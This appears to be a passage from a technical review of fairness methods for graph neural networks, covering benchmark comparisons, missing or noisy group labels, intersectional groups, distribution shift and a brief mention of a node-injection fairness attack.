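Sasaki's 2025 benchmark is the broadest recent comparison. It covers eight methods, including an ordinary network without a fairness method; four backbones; and three rules for when to stop training. This gives 96 combinations, which Sasaki ran on nine graphs with five random splits each, although some combinations were incompatible or ran out of memory or time. One rule maximises accuracy and another F1. The third maximises

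$$\text{accuracy}+\text{F1}-\tfrac12(\Delta SP+\Delta EO) .$$

Results often depended on the backbone and the stopping rule as well as the fairness method, and the stopping rule affected fairness particularly strongly on the three knowledge graphs. Methods that edit the data before training often improved fairness, while those that act during training more often improved accuracy, in several cases making predictions less fair.

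Across the combinations, higher accuracy went with larger gaps on the knowledge graphs but smaller gaps on Recidivism and the two full-size Pokec graphs. Label rates partly explain the pattern on the knowledge graphs, since an accurate classifier on Wikidata must predict "politician" far more often for men. But they don't explain it on YAGO, where the groups' label rates differ by only two points. These correlations also can't be read as trade-off curves, because they mix different methods and backbones. A badly trained network can be both less accurate and less fair, which would make accuracy and fairness appear to improve together.

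Sasaki concludes that careful selection can improve fairness on the older graphs without losing accuracy. But choosing the best of so many options exaggerates the benefit. If 96 independent combinations were equally fair, and ΔSP had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the combination with the best five-run average would look about 2.2 points fairer than it really was.

The benchmark also covers only two of the methods that rebalance what nodes receive from their neighbours, FairDrop and FairSIN. Sasaki left out EDITS because FairSIN had outperformed it in earlier work, but a benchmark should test such claims.

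Sasaki's two homophily figures for the small Pokec-n graph are probably swapped. They are listed as 59% of edges joining users from the same region and 95% joining users with the same label, but earlier measurements on the full graph were 96% for region and 75% for label. If the columns are also swapped for Wikidata, 44% of its edges join people of the same gender, rather than the 80% listed, which would be plausible for a graph of family relationships.

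### Results from more than one team

Comparing methods within one paper avoids most differences in data, but the competing methods may still be poorly tuned. BeMap reduces ΔSP on Pokec-z from 8.9 to 0.7 points, a change much larger than the variation between runs. FairProp's reductions on both Pokec graphs are also much larger than the variation between runs. But neither Sasaki nor Lu and colleagues tested BeMap, FairSample, GMMD or FairProp, and Kariotakis and Konar tested only their own method of the four, so the evidence for each comes mainly from the team that designed it.

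FairDrop has better evidence, because two other teams tested it against a plain GCN. The table gives ΔSP without and with FairDrop.

| Graph | Lin and colleagues | Sasaki |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 17.9 → 14.2 | 3.8 → 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 8.5 → 6.8 | 8.3 → 7.6 |
| Pokec-z | 8.9 → 9.5 | 7.1 → 10.6 |

The two teams disagree about the size of the gap on Credit, but both found that FairDrop reduced ΔSP on the similarity graphs and not on Pokec-z.

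Tests of EDITS agree on Credit but not on Pokec-z. On Credit, its own paper reports a 29% reduction in ΔSP, and Lin and colleagues found a similar 26%. On Pokec-z, Dong and colleagues halved ΔSP with EDITS, but in Lin and colleagues' tests ΔSP rose from 8.9 to 10.4 points.

Other teams have not reproduced FairSIN's large improvement on Pokec-n. In Yang and colleagues' tests, FairSIN reduced ΔSP from 3.8 to 0.6 points. In Sasaki's tests, ΔSP was 7.9 without FairSIN and 8.0 with it, and in Lu and colleagues' tests it was 1.6 in both cases. Lu and colleagues' result is weak evidence if most users in their data had the same label, but Sasaki's tests used only users with complete records.

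Simple rebalancing of the training data has broader support because it did well in three teams' tests. Two teams also found that ignoring the edges reduces ΔSP on both Pokec graphs compared with a GCN, by 1.2 to 2.0 points in Qian and colleagues' experiments and 1.7 to 2.0 in Jiang and colleagues'. These effects are small, so even a balancing method that removed all the bias introduced by Pokec's edges might improve ΔSP by only about two points.

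## Missing, multiple and shifting group labels

The standard benchmarks record every person's group, and most balancing methods rely on that. A bank or a social network often has much less information. *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes, 2025) cites a survey in which only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public. Labels can also be wrong, people belong to several groups at once, and a GNN may make predictions on a different graph from the one it was trained on.

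### Whose labels each method needs

The table is based on the methods' formulas and their designers' statements. A forward pass is one run of the network from features to predictions, so a method that needs group labels in every forward pass still needs them after training.

| Method | Whose group labels | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted loss, FairGB | People with training labels | Training |
| SF-GNN | Both ends of every edge | Training |
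| FairDrop | Both ends of every edge | Training, for each epoch's graph |
| EDITS | Everyone | Before training |
| BeMap | Everyone | Before training for the balance scores, then for each sample |
| FairSIN-F | Everyone | Before training, to fit the estimator |
| FairGAT | Every neighbour | Every forward pass |
| FMP, FairProp | Everyone | Every forward pass |

BeMap also needs group labels after training if it continues to sample balanced neighbourhoods. Once EDITS has repaired a graph, a model can make predictions on it without group labels, but the edges of anyone who joins later stay unrepaired until EDITS runs again.

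Methods in the last two rows require the operator to keep a current record of people's groups for as long as the system runs. On a graph, one person's recorded group also affects other people's predictions. If a person has 19 neighbours from one group and one from another, and the two groups are weighted equally, the lone neighbour gets 50% of the weight. Changing that neighbour's recorded group to the majority group would cut their weight to 5%. Someone who could watch the predictions change might be able to infer the neighbour's group.

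When a method uses the group attribute also matters if the law restricts its use in decisions. FairProp shifts each person's value by an amount that depends on their recorded group, so two otherwise identical applicants could get different decisions. This would be hard to defend under a rule against such treatment. SF-GNN and loss reweighting don't use the attribute as an input to the decision, although it influences the trained weights.

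Using group labels only during training may still be unlawful if an organisation can't collect them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, cite the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules for creditors as an example of why group labels are missing. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues write that EU law may permit processing special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and safeguards. Both papers mention the law only briefly, and neither examines whether a particular balancing method would comply.

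### How wrong labels undo the balance

Suppose a neighbourhood of 20 people, counting the node itself, has 15 members of group A and 5 of group B, and one label in five is wrong in each group. The records then show 13 people in A, of whom 12 really belong there, and 7 in B, of whom only 4 do. Equal weights for the recorded groups give group A a true share of

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{12}{13}+\frac12\cdot\frac{3}{7} \approx 68\% .$$

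A plain average would give group A 75% of the weight, so balancing removes less than a third of the imbalance. Errors distort the smaller group most, because even a few majority members mislabeled as belonging to it make up a large part of it. The next table shows group A's true share of the weight for other error rates, using average counts.

| True mix, A / B | Plain average | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
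|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 / 5 | 75% | 50% | 56% | 61% | 68% |
| 18 / 2 | 90% | 50% | 66% | 74% | 83% |

Equalising group means has the same weakness. With two equal groups and 20% of labels wrong at random, the means of the recorded groups differ by only 60% of the true gap. A single projection like FairProp's closes that recorded gap, but it moves a fifth of each true group in the wrong direction. The true gap therefore shrinks by 36% (60% of 60%) and 64% of it remains, although an auditor using the same labels would find no gap.

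### Filling in missing labels

FairGNN estimates missing labels with a separate network before it applies adversarial training. *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023) shows how such estimates can hide bias. In its toy example of credit decisions, the statistical parity gap is 0.25 among people whose gender is known. Giving everyone else the most common gender among their neighbours lowers the measured gap to 0.09, while another way of assigning the missing labels raises it to 0.47.

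Which labels are missing matters, as well as how many. Lina and Silva hid the labels of people with few connections, for whom a graph network's estimates tend to be worse. When fewer than half the labels were available, a GCN that filled in the rest consistently underestimated the true relationship between group and outcome. Hiding labels at random caused less error.

Their method, BFtS ("Better Fair than Sorry"), prepares for the worst case. One network classifies people, a second tries to identify their group from the classifier's representations, and a third fills in the missing labels. The third network minimises

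$$L_{\text{imputation}} - \beta\,L_{\text{bias}},$$

so it fits the known labels while choosing the unknown ones to make the classifier look as biased as possible. The classifier then learns to reduce that bias. The cost of this caution is that the classifier may give up accuracy to correct a gap that exists only in the imputed labels.

BFtS can also run without any group labels. The third network then learns from the task labels instead, on the assumption that people with the less desirable outcome belong to the disadvantaged group. The inferred groups therefore closely follow the task label, so hiding group membership conflicts with predicting the outcome. Even so, BFtS had a smaller ΔSP than RNF, another method that works without group labels, on all six standard graphs. On Recidivism, ΔSP was 8.0 points for BFtS and 11.7 for RNF, and on Pokec-n it was 4.3 for BFtS and 7.6 for RNF. The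 comparison doesn't include a plain GCN, so it doesn't show how much either method improved on one.

### A penalty on the labelled people only

Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues don't estimate missing labels. Their method, EOSP, adds two penalties to the loss and calculates both from the labelled training nodes:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\,\big|\bar p_{A}^{+}-\bar p_{B}^{+}\big| + \beta\,\big|\bar p_A-\bar p_B\big| .$$

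Here $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the groups' average predicted probabilities, and the plus sign marks averages over only people whose true label is positive. The second penalty is the usual parity penalty, and the first is its equal-opportunity version. Neither changes the aggregation rule, so EOSP can be added to any backbone or fairness method.

Across seven models and five graphs, EOSP reduced the average ΔSP in 31 of 35 cases and ΔEO in 28, but many of the changes were smaller than the standard deviations. The clearest success was on Credit, where a GCN's ΔSP fell from 9.6 to 1.5 points while its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, stayed at about 64%. The GCN didn't achieve this by labelling everyone positive, which would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. Credit also had 6,000 labelled people, compared with 100 on German, Recidivism and NBA.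 With only 100 labels, a group's average may cover just a few dozen people, which makes it a noisy estimate of how the model treats that group across the whole graph.

On the German dataset, EOSP raised GraphSAGE's ΔSP from 7.0 to 11.6 points. Searching for the penalty weights with 25 trials instead of 15 lowered it to 8.4, still above the original 7.0.

In another test, Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues labelled between 20% and 50% of the NBA players. With half of them labelled, ΔSP was 0.16 points, far below the average gap that chance alone produces on such a small test set, so it probably reflects one lucky split. The experiment also increased the number of task labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing more players' groups.

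EOSP needs more group labels than its loss uses. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues chose the penalty weights and the final epoch with a score that includes ΔSP and ΔEO on the validation nodes. On Recidivism, this requires knowing the race of about 4,700 people in addition to the 100 in training.

### Inferring the groups that a model treats differently

*One Fits All* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FairINV, which looks for groups itself rather than requiring group labels. It uses invariant learning, a technique that trains a model to perform equally well in different environments, and treats each group as an environment.

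FairINV starts with an ordinary trained network. A second network scores each edge, and a third uses the graph, the scores and the task labels to divide people into two groups. These two networks learn to maximise

$$\big\|\nabla_w R^S(w\circ\varphi)\big\| \quad\text{at } w=1 ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the ordinary network, $w$ rescales its output and $R^S$ is its loss in an inferred group. A large value means that rescaling the output would change that group's loss sharply, which indicates that the network fits the group badly. FairINV repeats the search three times to get three divisions, then trains a new network to minimise the variance of the losses across groups plus $\alpha$ times their mean.

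Equal losses across groups don't guarantee statistical parity, since a classifier that makes no mistakes has equal losses but can still give groups positive predictions at different rates. The inferred groups may also have little to do with any attribute that matters to the people concerned.

The table shows ΔSP, measured for one attribute at a time, for a GCN and for a single FairINV model per graph.

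| Graph | Attribute | GCN | FairINV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | Race | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Recidivism | Gender | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Pokec-z | Region | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Pokec-z | Age | 33.1 | 27.5 |
| Pokec-n | Region | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Pokec-n | Gender | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Pokec-n | Age | 40.1 | 40.1 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure on age in Pokec-n to their crude split of users at the median age. But they split users in Pokec-z the same way, and the gap there fell by more than five points.

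FairINV's largest drop, from 36.3 to 0.8 points for gender on German, is more simply explained by the model labelling nearly everyone positive. Labelling everyone positive on that graph would give an F1 of about 82.4%, and FairINV's F1 was 82.4%.

These experiments also don't test whether FairINV can find a group that the data doesn't record. Zhu and colleagues put the sensitive attribute back into the features so they could compare FairINV with other methods, and the other attributes in the table were already features.

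### Using gradients instead of groups

Grad2Fair, the 2026 method that gives extra weight to misclassified people with large gradients, doesn't assign anyone to a group. Zhu and colleagues first train a deliberately biased network. After a short warm-up, it learns only from the training nodes it is most confident about, usually the top half. They reason that because networks learn easy shortcuts first, training this way exaggerates the difference between people who fit the majority pattern and people who don't.

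For each training node $u$ that the biased network misclassifies, they calculate how strongly its loss responds to small changes in the node's features. They rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, call the result $\tilde k_u$, and train a new network from scratch with the weights

$$w_u = \begin{cases} 1+\lambda\,\tilde k_u & \text{if the biased network misclassified } u \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

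The table gives accuracy and ΔSP for this method and two others that work without group labels. Fairwos, from *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024), infers stand-ins for the missing attribute. FairGKD trains teacher networks on the features alone or the edges alone, then trains the final network to imitate them.

| Graph and backbone | Plain network | Fairwos | FairGKD | Grad2Fair |
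|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GCN | 73.8 / 11.9 | 74.5 / 10.5 | 73.7 / 11.8 | 75.0 / 4.7 |
| Credit, GIN | 74.6 / 11.3 | 72.5 / 11.0 | 74.9 / 10.6 | 74.8 / 4.9 |
| Pokec-z, GIN | 68.3 / 3.6 | 68.9 / 6.5 | 68.0 / 1.8 | 66.7 / 1.6 |

Part of the improvement on Credit with GCN comes from labelling more people positive. Judging from accuracy and F1, Grad2Fair correctly labelled about 9% of people negative, compared with 14% for the plain network. With GIN, the shares were 12% and 13%, so the improvement there is more convincing. Fairwos increased ΔSP on Pokec-z, which illustrates the risk of relying on inferred attributes.

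The evidence that the deliberately biased first stage helps is weak. Removing it improved fairness in most of the tests, and the published Grad2Fair results on Credit and Pokec-n were obtained without it. On Pokec-z, the two regions' gradients overlapped almost completely before this stage, and with GCN the difference between their averages grew only from 0.000024 to 0.000029 afterwards. Most of the improvement in fairness appears to come from weighting misclassified people.

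Zhu and colleagues also tried up to 20 values of $\lambda$ but did not explain how they chose among them. Choosing by ΔSP would require the group labels that the method is meant to do without.

### More than two groups

With $G$ groups, equal weighting gives each group $1/G$ of the total. If a neighbourhood contains $n_g$ members of group $g$, each of them gets a weight of $1/(G\,n_g)$, and the effective number of neighbours is

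$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g} .$$

If 20 people are split 12, 4, 3 and 1 between four groups, weighting the groups equally gives an effective sample size of 9.6. The only member of the smallest group then has a quarter of the total weight. Deleting people until the groups were equal in size would leave only four people.

The formula requires every group to be present in the neighbourhood. A natural fallback is to divide the weight equally among the groups present, as Fairwalk does, but people then average over different mixtures of groups. Suppose groups A and B have a mean of 0 and group C has a mean of 3. A neighbourhood with all three groups has an expected average of 1, while one without C has an expected average of 0. If members of A lack contacts in C more often than members of other groups do, a gap remains between the groups' expected averages.

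Combining attributes makes it much more common for a neighbourhood to lack at least one group. Two yes-or-no attributes define four groups, and three define eight. The table shows how often a neighbourhood of 20 people would contain every group in the best case, where groups are the same size and people form links at random.

| Attributes | Groups | Average members per group | Neighbourhoods with every group |
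|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 53% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.25 | 0.04% |

When groups are uneven in size, combining attributes leaves some groups missing from neighbourhoods sooner. If two unrelated attributes each split people nine to one, the smallest of the four groups has 1% of the population, and only 18% of 20-person neighbourhoods include any of its members. Segregation makes this worse. Most Pokec-z users have no neighbour from the other region, so both of that region's gender groups are missing from their neighbourhoods.

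Balancing each attribute separately is easier, but it can miss the intersections. A neighbourhood of ten young women and ten older men is balanced by gender and by age, but has no young men or older women. Fairness measures that treat each attribute separately can also miss differences between intersecting groups. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of young women and older men, but only 20% of older women and young men. If the four groups are equal in size, the approval rate is 40% for each gender and each age group. Both statistical parity gaps are zero, although approval rates differ by up to 40 percentage points between the intersecting groups. FairINV's tests on several attributes would not detect this difference because they evaluate one attribute at a time.

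FairProp doesn't need members of every group in each neighbourhood, only enough in the whole graph to estimate each group's mean reliably.

### When the graph changes after training

A graph neural network may be trained on one province's social network and used to make predictions on another's, where even a simple balancing rule can fail. If everyone in the training graph has neighbours from the other group, giving those neighbours half the total weight closes the expected gap between the groups. In a new graph where only 60% of each group has such neighbours, the same rule leaves 40% of the gap.

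Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts*, relate this problem to neighbourhood balance. For each node, they take the difference between the shares of same-group and other-group people in its neighbourhood, ignoring the sign, and call the average over all nodes $u$. It is 0 if every neighbourhood is balanced and 1 if every neighbourhood contains only one group. They then consider people with the same label and measure how far the members of one group lie from their nearest counterparts in the other after one round of averaging. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest such distance $\eta$ satisfies

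$$\eta^2 \le d\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)\Big(1+4\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2/\delta)}{d}}\Big) + d\,u^2(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the group means and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ the standard deviations. The equalised odds gap is at most a constant times the average of $\eta$ over the two labels. (Equalised odds compares the groups' accuracy among truly positive people and among truly negative people. Li and colleagues write the average of the two differences as ΔEO, so their figures aren't comparable with equal opportunity gaps.)

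Under a second bound, moving to a new graph can increase the equalised odds gap by at most a constant times the sum of four distances, one for each combination of group and label. Each distance measures how far the new graph's representations lie from the nearest ones in the training graph.

The first bound changes little with balance when the groups overlap heavily. With means 0.2 apart and standard deviations of 1, moving from perfect balance to complete segregation raises the limit on $\eta$ by at most 1%. The spread terms don't shrink as neighbourhoods grow, even though averaging over more people reduces the spread.

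Li and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they altered the edges of two communities from the Recidivism graph to vary the balance between same-group and other-group neighbours. Most of the models they tested were fairest when neighbourhoods were close to balanced, and the equalised odds gap widened as either kind of neighbour came to dominate. Accuracy tended to rise with the share of same-group neighbours, who often had the same label.

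FatraGNN trains on artificial versions of the original graph that make fairness harder to achieve. It adds and removes edges to make neighbourhoods less balanced, and a generator alters the features to widen the fairness gap while keeping them close to the real data. The network learns to give people with the same group and label similar representations in the real and artificial graphs. FatraGNN also uses adversarial training to make group membership harder to infer from these representations.

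Li and colleagues trained on Pokec-z and tested on Pokec-n. A plain GCN had an accuracy of 54.8% and a ΔSP of 7.4 points, compared with 62.0% and 1.3 for FatraGNN. The shift seems to have hurt the GCN's accuracy more than its fairness, since GCNs that Lin, Qian and Sasaki trained and tested on Pokec-n had accuracies of 66% to 70% and a similar ΔSP. In a second test, Li and colleagues trained on one community of the Recidivism graph and tested on four others. FatraGNN had a smaller ΔSP than the GCN on all four and was slightly more accurate, but RFR, an existing method for fairness under distribution shift, had a smaller ΔSP than FatraGNN on one.

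### Nodes added to cause harm

An attacker can also alter a graph to make a network's predictions less fair. NIFA, an attack Luo and colleagues presented in 2024, does this by adding nodes. It leaves accuracy largely intact, so an operator who monitored only accuracy could miss it.

In *Reassessing Fairness*, Figge, Gunneweg and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on several datasets and architectures. They confirmed that the attack consistently worsened statistical parity and equal opportunity on standard graph networks without much loss of accuracy. They could only partly confirm that it was more effective than earlier attacks, because they had trouble reproducing the earlier ones. The attack also worked when the sensitive attribute had more than two values, and its effect varied with the graph's homophily.
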